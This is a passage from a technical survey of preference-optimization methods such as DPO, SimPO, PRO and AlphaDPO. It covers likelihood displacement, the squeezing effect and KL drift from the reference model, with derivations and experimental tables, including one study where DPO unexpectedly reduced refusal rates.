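The proposition requires that the null space contain a non-zero change that affects only stored responses, and that every prompt have at least one response that is absent from the data. Under these conditions, the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on absent responses. The proof constructs them by starting from one minimum, lowering the log-probabilities of some stored responses without changing any gap, and moving the removed probability to an absent response so that the total is still one.

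The second condition holds for any realistic dataset. Rafailov and colleagues regard the first as harder to meet, and give an example with conflicting preferences. One comparison ranks response 1 above response 2, another ranks 2 above 1, and response 3 never appears. DPO's loss is then as low for a policy that splits its probability evenly between responses 1 and 2 as for one that puts nearly all of it on response 3. But a single pair also meets the first condition, because lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount doesn't change the gap between them. Conflict still matters, because the proposition describes minima of DPO's loss, and the loss has no minimum when the preferences are unanimous.

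To test whether training finds such policies, the researchers built a toy model of text generation called a Tree MDP. Starting from a single state, a small recurrent network makes three choices, each with three options, much as a language model picks one token after another. They first trained the network with supervised learning on three of the 27 possible sequences. They then trained it on one preference between two of those three, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

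With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data and tended to concentrate on a few of them. The probability of the sequences in the preference pair could fall a great deal. Changing β made little difference. The DPO runs were noisy, and some kept much of their probability on the preferred sequence. The researchers deliberately chose an extreme case, a single comparison, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen without a language model but doesn't estimate how often it happens with one.

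### When one update lowers the preferred response

The algebra allows the common level to rise as well as fall. Which way it goes depends on the gradients. Write *g_w* and *g_l* for the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. After one small step of gradient descent on the pair, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{preferred: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } g_w\!\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

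Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the equivalent formula for probabilities. The gap widens by the difference between the two expressions, which is the squared length of *g_w* − *g_l* and so never negative. The preferred response becomes less likely if the overlap *g_w*·*g_l* is larger than ‖*g_w*‖². This requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. With lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, the preferred response's log-probability changes by −0.6 units and the rejected one's by −2.4, so the gap grows by 1.8 while both responses become less likely.

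Jian and colleagues tracked these quantities while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model. The expression for the preferred response was positive at first and later became negative, and the response's log-probability rose slowly before it fell.

Razin and colleagues trace the overlap to the vectors a language model uses to score tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector called the hidden state, and it has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden state in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic, with No at (2, 0), Never at (3, 1) and Yes at (−2, 0). Training then pushes the hidden state in the direction (−1, −1), and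 adding that vector to it changes No's score by −2, Never's by −4 and Yes's by +2. No's score rises relative to Never's, as intended, but both fall relative to Yes's.

Training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes the probability of "No" up, so whether "No" ends up more or less likely depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that when each response is a single token, the preferred token can't become less likely if the hidden state is frozen.

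They tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After supervised training, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one randomly chosen prompt with one-word answers, and repeated this for up to ten prompts per setting. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Training preference | Preferred word's probability | Gains for words with another meaning |
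|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability moved to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". Words with a different meaning became more likely only when the preferred and rejected answers were close in meaning. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to long responses, competition among many training examples, or limited model capacity. Displacement still occurred with a single prompt and one-token answers, so neither long responses nor competing examples are necessary for it.

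The reversals of meaning didn't last, however. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 "no" with a leading space had gained the most. In Llama-3-8B, "Sure" itself had gained the most by step 25. The table doesn't show this recovery because it uses the worst stretch of each run.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues score each pair by the similarity of its hidden states. If *H_w* and *H_l* are the sums of the hidden states along the preferred and rejected responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

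$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\!\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden states in place of gradients. The researchers ranked the pairs in two standard preference datasets by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-scored answers to general instructions, the groups' CHES ranking exactly matched their ranking by severity of displacement in every model. Training on low-scoring groups even raised the preferred responses' log-probabilities. Displacement wasn't predicted by the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, or by a comparison of only the last hidden states.

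CHES partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. This fits the gradient account, in which displacement requires the rejected response to have the larger gradient.

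### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

In the experiment with the clearest safety implications, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests refuse more. They used about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and set 15% aside. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the winner. The researchers then trained each model on its own responses with DPO for one epoch.

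On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell similarly on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

Because the models were already fairly safe, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on such a pair is like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never". It lowers the probability of both refusals and shifts some of that probability to compliant responses. Training only on pairs with two refusals reduced the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with two compliant responses. With human-labelled pairs that always set a refusal against a compliant answer, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate didn't fall.

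Filtering by a length-adjusted CHES score also worked. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusals above their starting level, and by more than training on all the pairs with an added supervised loss term. But 5% of this training set is about 18 pairs, which fit into one batch of 32, so one pass over them is a single update, compared with about a dozen for the full dataset. The filtered run therefore had better pairs but also much less training. Less training could explain why refusals didn't collapse, though not why they increased.

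The learning rate also matters when interpreting these numbers. The researchers chose the largest one that still lowered the loss, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is ten times what Rafailov and colleagues used in their summarisation experiments. Training on the human-labelled pairs used 10⁻⁶. A lower rate on the original pairs might have reduced refusals less. Even so, a developer watching only the training loss would not have noticed that the run more than halved Llama's refusal rate.

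### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a second mechanism, which comes from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose a training step of size η only trains the model to make one token less likely, and can adjust every token's score freely. The step lowers that token's score by η(1 − *p*) and raises every other token's score by η*p*, where *p* is each token's own current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

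The table works this out for four tokens and η = 2.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.06 |

Pushing down the unlikely token D frees less than 0.05 of probability, yet A gains 0.19 because B and C also lose probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected response is improbable and the model's predictions are already concentrated on a few tokens, as they usually are after pretraining. Pushing down A, the most likely token, instead raises the probability of all the others.

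DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If each response is a single token and token scores can change independently, the side effects of the two pushes cancel exactly, so the step raises the preferred token's score, lowers the rejected token's and leaves the others unchanged. Longer responses don't allow this cancellation because, once the two texts differ, each push acts on predictions in a different context. The downward push then squeezes probability in contexts where no upward push offsets it.

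Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They tracked the probabilities of the responses in these pairs and of other texts, including paraphrases by ChatGPT. During DPO, the preferred response, the rejected response and the paraphrases of each became less likely. The probability of the rejected response's paraphrases fell faster than that of the preferred response's paraphrases.

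To find where the probability had gone, the researchers summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves more slowly, from −130 to −90. The models were giving more probability to tokens that were already the most likely, which may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. Eight epochs is long for DPO, so the effect is probably larger here than in ordinary use.

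Jian and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small experiment. They asked their small Qwen model for 11 × 12, sampled 500 answers, and ran DPO on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's single most likely answer. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the omitted answer also became more likely, although no comparison supported it.

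Ren and Sutherland tested a counterintuitive remedy. Before DPO, they ran supervised training on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected responses would be more likely when DPO began pushing them down. The model trained this way was slightly worse before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, its answers beat those of the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. It is encouraging that both judges preferred the new method, but the gap between the two win rates is large.

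The same reasoning gives one explanation of why DPO tends to work better on responses the model has recently written. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that a rejected response sampled from the model is more likely to lie where the model's confidence is high, so lowering its probability causes less squeezing. But the refusal experiment used the models' own responses and still went badly, while human-labelled responses from other models caused no displacement. Sampling from the model may weaken the squeezing effect, but it doesn't help if both responses in a pair say much the same thing.

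Two later papers examine the downward push. In models that process both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) ties squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks well below the preferred ones. DPO gives such pairs a small weight, but the rejected response often still contributes a gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the push grows fastest along directions in which the loss curves steeply. It proposes using an existing optimiser that discourages steep curvature, without changing the preference data or the loss formula.

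### When a fall is expected

Some displacement comes with any movement away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues note that if the reference model had supervised training on the preferred responses, the average log-ratio on those responses is roughly minus the forward KL. This average starts at zero and can't be positive, so it has to fall as soon as the policy changes.

Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over ten kinds of answer, all of which appear among the preferred responses. Training shifts 95% of the probability onto the best five. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls by 0.83 nats, even though the model now gives better answers. In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, win rates also improved at first as this average fell, and declined only after it had fallen further.

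Razin and colleagues also accept that displacement is probably benign in much ordinary preference training, since DPO has made many models better at following instructions. The average log-probability of varied answers can fall because the model has become more selective. A fall is more worrying when the preferred response is a refusal and the main alternative is to comply. A developer can't distinguish these cases by log-probability alone, and needs to read or score what the model now writes.

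Removing the downward push could also make DPO generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of DPO that raises preferred responses from the part that lowers rejected ones. The lowering part had no clear influence on behaviour close to the training data, but later in training it helped shape behaviour further from that data. The paper suggests this may be one reason why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

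### Penalties that reach beyond the pairs

An extra term in the loss can constrain how likely the two responses are overall. This term can be a supervised loss on the preferred response or a penalty for changing the probabilities of responses outside the dataset.

Guo and colleagues start by splitting DPO's loss into two parts. If the average runs over all possible pairs of responses, drawn from a distribution μ, the loss has the same gradient as

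$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12 \,\big\|\, \sigma(\beta[\rho(y_1)-\rho(y_2)])\big)\Big]$$

Here *s(y)* is the response's win rate against other responses minus one half, and ρ is again the log-ratio to the reference model. The KL compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with the model's implied probability of preferring *y₁*. The first part makes responses that usually win more likely and those that usually lose less likely. The second part penalises any difference between the two log-ratios, as if every pair were a tie. If μ covers every possible response, it is zero only when the policy equals the reference model.

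Ordinary DPO computes both parts of its loss only on the stored pairs, which leaves the common level of the responses' probabilities unconstrained. But the second part doesn't use preference labels, so it can also cover responses outside the labelled data. Proximalized Preference Optimization, or PRO, extends it to all of them. Because they can't all be enumerated, PRO groups them into one "hyper response" whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses. For preference pairs, this amounts to running DPO with extra comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response.

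In the three-response example, with β = 1, the penalties for breaking those two ties add up to about 0.37 for policy A and 3.7 for policy B. The losses are no longer equal, so minimising the loss favours A.

The protection is weaker in a real language model. A labelled response of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one under both the policy and the reference model, and its log-ratio is practically zero. The extra ties then pull each labelled response's log-ratio back towards zero. This fixes the common level, but it doesn't restrain how the policy redistributes probability among the unseen responses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this gap but consider it less serious than DPO's, because the total probability is fixed and nearly all unseen responses start out extremely unlikely. However, a new habit such as flattery can spread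 across millions of unlikely responses without any one of them becoming common.

In tests on HH-RLHF with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO's responses grew much longer during training and its win rate dropped, while PRO's response length and win rate stayed steady. But the freedom to shift the likelihoods of both responses together can't be the only cause of growing length. KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, has no such freedom in its loss, yet its average response grew from 114 to 236 tokens and its win rate fell by 6.6 points.

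On Mistral-7B, with the best β for each method, the pairwise version of PRO beat DPO by 29.0% to 19.2% on a test of following precise instructions and by about 2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The two were close on raw AlpacaEval win rate and on a science test. A harsher test used a dataset of single labelled responses with 99% of the good ones removed. At its earlier settings, PRO produced strings of meaningless tokens and won only 5.6% of comparisons. Multiplying β by ten or a hundred didn't fix this, but giving the tie penalty more weight raised the win rate to 57.2%, so even a penalty that applies to responses outside the data has to be strong enough for the dataset.

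*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) measures KL more directly, using responses that the policy itself generates. Its preference loss contains no reference model, and a separate term penalises reverse KL. Because the method computes this term token by token on the policy's own responses, it can detect new behaviour that the stored pairs miss, but training is no longer strictly offline. To save computation, the policy generates a new batch only once every several steps, and training reuses that batch in between.

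An ablation on Llama2-7B kept the preference loss and changed only the regulariser. The penalty on generated text reached a win rate of 60.8% against the starting model. Two versions that computed a KL-like penalty on stored responses reached 59.7% and 59.9%, and a supervised loss term reached 54.1%. The benchmark has 805 questions, so a one-point difference could be due to chance. The ablation compares each version's best win rate, where runaway drift is least likely to show, so it is weak evidence of how well each penalty would limit drift in a model trained for too long.

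## How far do methods without a reference model move?

SimPO is a good test of how much the reference model matters because, unlike ORPO and CPO, it has no supervised term that could limit drift instead. If the reference model limits drift much, SimPO's policies should move further from their starting distribution than DPO's.

### What SimPO's loss asks for

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to fix a mismatch in DPO. A trained model picks each token by its current probability, but DPO scores a response by how much its probability has changed since the start. Among the training pairs that a DPO-trained model scored correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability per token almost half the time. SimPO uses that average as the score:

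$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the response. Dividing by length matters because each extra token lowers the total log-probability, and without the division the model wrote long, repetitive text.

Training pushes on each pair with a weight of

$$w = \sigma\big(\gamma - \beta\,(\bar s_w - \bar s_l)\big)$$

where *s̄* is again the average log-probability per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, a pair whose responses have equal averages gets a weight of 0.83. The weight falls to one half only when the preferred response leads by γ/β, or 0.8 nats per token. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) criticises this feature, because the loss keeps pushing hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Past the target the push weakens, but it never quite stops.

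The table shows the settings that Meng and colleagues chose for four starting models. The "Base" models had received only supervised training on a chat dataset, while the "Instruct" models were finished chat models.

| Starting model | β | γ | Target lead, γ/β (nats per token) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
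| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

These targets are large. If both responses have 200 tokens, a lead of 0.8 nats per token comes to 160 nats, whereas DPO's balance under the quadratic approximation is 20 nats when β is 0.1. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since SimPO's is based on the policy's own log-probabilities and DPO's on changes from the reference model. Still, from the formulas alone, one would expect SimPO to move further.

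Çağatan and Akgün show where the loss would lead if training could run to its end. Without the length division and the margin, which they treat as practical additions, SimPO is related to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning in the same way that DPO is related to the KL-regularised kind. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is DPO's ideal policy without the reference model. Suppose the starting model spells a word correctly 10,000 times for every time it misspells it, and the judges ignore spelling, so both versions earn the same reward. DPO's ideal policy keeps that ratio, while the policy above produces both spellings equally often because it depends only on the rewards. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that, without a reference policy, training SimPO to convergence is "never feasible". Any usable SimPO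 model therefore depends partly on stopping training well before the optimum.

### The three reasons for low KL

Meng and colleagues nevertheless report a low KL divergence from the starting model. They attribute this to a small learning rate, preference data that cover many domains and tasks, and large language models' natural ability to learn new things without forgetting old ones.

Of these factors, their experiments isolate only the learning rate, and they measure benchmark scores, not KL. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct further, the highest of three learning rates gave the best chat scores but seriously damaged maths and general knowledge. The lower rates mostly preserved both. This is decent evidence that a low learning rate protects abilities, but it only suggests that a low rate also limits KL.

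Meng and colleagues took all their preference-training prompts from UltraFeedback, so they have no narrow dataset with which to test the effect of breadth. Their results do include an incidental test of the third reason, robustness to forgetting, in a different model. Gemma-2-9B-it's scores hardly changed with the learning rate, and they suspect an underlying difference between the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 checkpoints. If so, robustness to forgetting depends on the particular model, and a developer can't assume it of large models in general.

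An experiment by Çağatan and Akgün also bears on the last two reasons. They ran SimPO on Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, using a single summarisation task instead of broad chat data. Every run over-optimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the rate Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-Instruct, but SimPO worked well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. We would expect this if broad data and a strong model allow a higher learning rate, but the model and the data changed together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered.

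Meng and colleagues searched the same range of learning rates for every method they compared, including DPO, and trained each for one epoch with batches of 128 pairs. As Çağatan and Akgün point out, one of SimPO's Llama 3 configurations used a higher learning rate than DPO, so SimPO's low KL isn't simply the result of gentler training.

### KL at different values of β

Meng and colleagues measured KL on held-out preferred responses throughout training in the Mistral-Base setting. Raising β lowered KL for both SimPO and DPO, with a larger reduction for DPO at high values of β.

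The formulas suggest why β has this effect in SimPO, even though it isn't a penalty coefficient there. With γ fixed at 1.6, raising β from 2 to 10 cuts the target lead, γ/β, from 0.8 to 0.16 nats per token, so the policy needs to move less on each pair before the gradient fades. The formulas also suggest why the effect is weaker than in DPO. As β grows, DPO's target shrinks towards no change from the reference model, while SimPO's shrinks towards equal average probabilities for the two responses. A policy that starts out ranking many pairs wrongly has to move some distance to reach that point.

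A smaller β gave better chat scores in this setting despite the higher KL. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may have little benefit. A β of 10 did better in some other settings, such as Llama-3-Instruct. This fits their explanation, since Llama-3-Instruct is a much stronger starting point.

In the Base settings, the held-out responses are UltraFeedback answers written by other language models, and the starting model's supervised training used a different dataset, UltraChat. The responses are therefore poor substitutes for samples from the policy or the reference model, and the measured KL could miss new behaviors. The measurement also excludes the rejected responses, where much of the movement may occur.

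Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned SimPO runs, but they warn that without regularisation against the reference model, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates. As with DPO, the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so a pair with average log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.8 per token has the same loss as a pair with −5.0 and −5.8.

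### Raising the margin

A developer can make SimPO push the scores of preferred and rejected responses further apart by raising the margin γ. As Meng and colleagues raised it, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell, which is the usual pattern of over-optimization.

A larger margin also spread out the scores and lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Meng and colleagues say this helps at first but can eventually lead to degeneration. They suspect a trade-off between learning the preferences accurately and keeping sensible probabilities for the text, but leave the question open.

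Removing the margin (γ = 0) also lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from 21.5% to 16.8% for Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 30.9% for Mistral-Instruct. Mistral-Instruct's smaller drop is unsurprising because its margin was only 0.3 to begin with.

In the Pythia-1B runs, Çağatan and Akgün tried margins from 0 to 2 at the higher learning rate. Every margin, even zero, produced extreme falls in log-probability, and larger margins made the falls worse. DPO, by contrast, is known to work at that learning rate. At the lower rate, a suitable margin helped. The same margin can therefore help or harm, depending on how far the optimiser can move during the run.

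### A comparison on the models' own responses

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured KL on responses that the trained models generated, which shows drift much better than measuring it on stored text. They compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO), which divides each of DPO's log-ratios by the response's length.

The researchers started from Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model, gave it supervised training, and chose the checkpoint that did best on the test set. They then ran preference training on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, and tested the models on prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF. A separate reward model scored the answers. They tried one or three epochs, several learning rates, five values of β for DPO, six for LN-DPO, and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. The experiments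 took roughly 86,000 GPU hours.

At its best setting, DPO had a KL of 55.0. SimPO's was 20.7% lower and LN-DPO's 26.0% lower. The table converts the reported percentages to absolute values and adds a row for KL divided by average response length.

| Best setting of each method | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the starting model (nats) | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| Average response length (tokens) | 119.8 | 100.8 | 92.4 |
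| KL divided by length | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Reward-model score, relative to DPO | – | +0.3% | +2.7% |

SimPO had a lower total KL than DPO only because its responses were 22.9% shorter. Per token, its policy was about as far from the starting model as DPO's. LN-DPO was the only one of the three that stayed closer in both total and per-token KL.

None of these policies stayed very close to the starting model. A KL of 0.46 nats per token means that a typical token in the model's answers was over 50% more probable under the trained policy than under the starting model. The measured value isn't quite the reverse KL of the policy itself, though, because Ahrabian and colleagues sampled from a sharpened version of each policy, using a temperature of 0.7 and discarding the least likely tokens.

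The best models were also close in quality. SimPO's answers beat DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. SimPO had almost five times as many method-specific settings to choose from as DPO, and so more chances to find a good one. A lead this small is therefore weak evidence that SimPO's loss function is better.

When Ahrabian and colleagues included weaker settings by comparing the top 10% of each method's runs, the order changed and DPO had the lower KL. They attribute this to many DPO runs having failed to learn much beyond the starting model. A run that learns nothing has a KL of zero, so a method can have a low KL because many of its runs failed. The quality scores fit this explanation, since DPO's win rate against SimPO dropped from 47.5% to 44.3% when the comparison used each method's 75th-percentile run instead of its best.

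A fairer test would compare the methods at equal quality. The methods are closer to equal quality at their best settings than at weaker ones, and at those best settings, lacking a reference model doesn't seem to have caused unusual drift. Ahrabian and colleagues still warn that SimPO can diverge drastically, and suggest LN-DPO for developers who need to protect a model's other abilities. For most purposes, they recommend starting with SimPO because its results depended less on the exact settings.

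### Is the reference model mainly a margin?

If SimPO drifts about as much as DPO, that supports Çağatan and Akgün's view that the reference model mainly supplies a margin for each pair. Lee and colleagues also write DPO in this form, and Ahrabian and colleagues describe LN-DPO as SimPO with a margin of this kind:

$$\gamma_{\text{pair}} = \beta\left(\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

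The margin is larger where the reference model already favours the preferred response. Ahrabian and colleagues think this makes LN-DPO less sensitive to wrong labels, because it concentrates on easy pairs. Çağatan and Akgün suggest the opposite pattern, with smaller margins for easy examples and larger ones for hard examples. The formula supports Ahrabian and colleagues if "easy" means that the reference model already ranks the pair correctly.

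If the reference model already supplies a margin, adding a fixed one to DPO should bring little benefit. When Meng and colleagues added one, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.2% in the Mistral-Base setting and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% in the Mistral-Instruct setting. SimPO, which has no other source of a margin, did worse in both settings without its fixed margin.

Adding length normalisation to DPO raised its win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% in the Base setting, close to SimPO's 21.5%. Most of SimPO's advantage there seems to come from averaging over tokens rather than from replacing the reference model's per-pair margin with a fixed one. In the Instruct setting, however, length normalisation lowered DPO's win rate to 21.7%, far below SimPO's 32.1%, so the fixed margin did much better than the per-pair one.

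### Adding the reference model back to SimPO

*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that SimPO is DPO with a uniform reference model, one that assigns every token the same probability. This is nearly right. With length normalisation, a uniform model gives every response the same average log-probability, so the reference margin is zero and can't account for SimPO's positive γ. Without length normalisation, the margin depends on the difference in length between the two responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, ten extra tokens change it by about 104 nats before scaling by β. *AlphaDPO* gets a constant margin by assuming that preferred and rejected responses come from distinct subsets of the vocabulary, which isn't true of ordinary text.

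Their method doesn't depend on this argument. AlphaDPO keeps SimPO's loss but gives each pair its own margin:

$$\gamma_{\text{pair}} = \gamma + \alpha M^*$$

*M\** is βΔ, the gap that DPO uses, rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. Pairs on which the policy has moved further than average in the preferred direction get a larger margin. With γ = 0.4 and α = 0.2, which Wu and colleagues used in one Llama 3 setting, the margin is 0.6 for a pair one standard deviation above the average and 0.2 for a pair one standard deviation below. The average margin stays at γ, so the reference model changes how strongly training pushes on each pair without reducing the overall push. Setting α to zero gives SimPO.

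AlphaDPO is a useful check on the margin interpretation because it adds information from the reference model to SimPO only as a margin. As α increased, KL stayed about the same as SimPO's or fell slightly, as we would expect if a reference model used this way has little control over how far the policy moves. When Wu and colleagues compared four checkpoints from each run, AlphaDPO's win rate declined only modestly as KL grew, which they interpret as less over-optimization. However, they measured KL on stored preferred and rejected responses, so we can learn little from the curves about what the policies had started to write.

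The AlphaDPO paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect control of KL. Under an approximation, AlphaDPO's extra term equals the difference between two token-by-token KL divergences, one along the rejected response and one along the preferred response. But this difference stays at zero if both divergences grow equally, so it doesn't limit either one.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues changed what information went into the margin. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

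| Information added to SimPO's fixed margin | Llama-3-Instruct | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (SimPO) | 55.6 | 30.2 |
| Reference model's preference between the responses | 56.3 | 28.6 |
| The same preference with its sign reversed | 56.3 | 32.2 |
| Policy's movement from the reference model (AlphaDPO) | 58.7 | 32.3 |

Reversing the reference model's preference between the two responses in each pair made no difference for Llama and seems to have helped Mistral, which suggests that the preference wasn't useful. Wu and colleagues also found that this preference fluctuated more or less at random during training. This may be because, in these settings, the starting model wrote both responses and a separate reward model chose the winner, so there's no reason for the starting model to assign the winner a higher probability. AlpacaEval scores have a standard deviation of more than a point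 in comparable runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

How a reference model enters the loss can also matter more than whether it is included. AlphaDPO treats each pair's target margin as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. When Wu and colleagues let the gradient flow through the margin, with the reference model still in the loss, the Llama model's win rate fell to 2.7%, compared with 24.0% before any preference training. This is probably because the policy could then lower its loss by shrinking the target margin instead of meeting it.

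The closest test of the margin interpretation for KL on generated text is the comparison between LN-DPO and SimPO in the Phi-3 grid. Both methods average over tokens, and they differ mainly in whether the margin comes from the reference model or is fixed. SimPO's KL was 7% higher per response and about 17% higher per token, with a slightly better score. A fixed margin seems to replace much of what the reference model contributes, though perhaps not all of it. This comparison uses only the best setting of each method for one starting model, and a difference of this size could easily change with a different β or learning rate.

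## Does a fixed pool of responses limit drift?

SimPO has no reference model, yet in the Phi-3 comparison it moved about as far from the starting model as DPO did. Both methods train on a fixed pool of responses, which might limit their drift, depending on how training uses the pool. If a model imitates the best responses in a pool it generated itself, its target is close to the starting model, and a short proof bounds the distance. No such bound applies when the model learns to separate good responses from bad ones.

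### Imitating the best of N

In best-of-N sampling, the starting model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Sampling this way defines a new policy, π_N, whose distance from the starting model has a simple limit:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

To see why, rank everything the starting model might write by reward, and describe each response by its percentile *u*, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N samples lands below *u* only if all N do, which has probability *u*^N, so its density is *Nu*^(N−1). The KL divergence between the two distributions of percentiles is

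$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log u\,du \;=\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Each real response covers a small range of percentiles, and merging percentiles can only reduce the KL, so the formula is an upper bound. Many papers had treated it as the exact value until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) corrected them. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 at N = 64 and keeps growing. The bound is nearly exact when the most likely response has a probability far below 1/N², which is normal for long answers but not for one-word answers.

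The table lists the bound, the limit on forward KL, and the highest possible win rate against the starting model, as judged by the reward model, for three values of N. The same calculation gives a forward KL limit of N − 1 − log N, and the highest possible win rate is N/(N+1).

| N | Reverse KL, at most (nats) | Forward KL, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 67% |
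| 5 | 0.81 | 2.39 | 83% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 | 98% |

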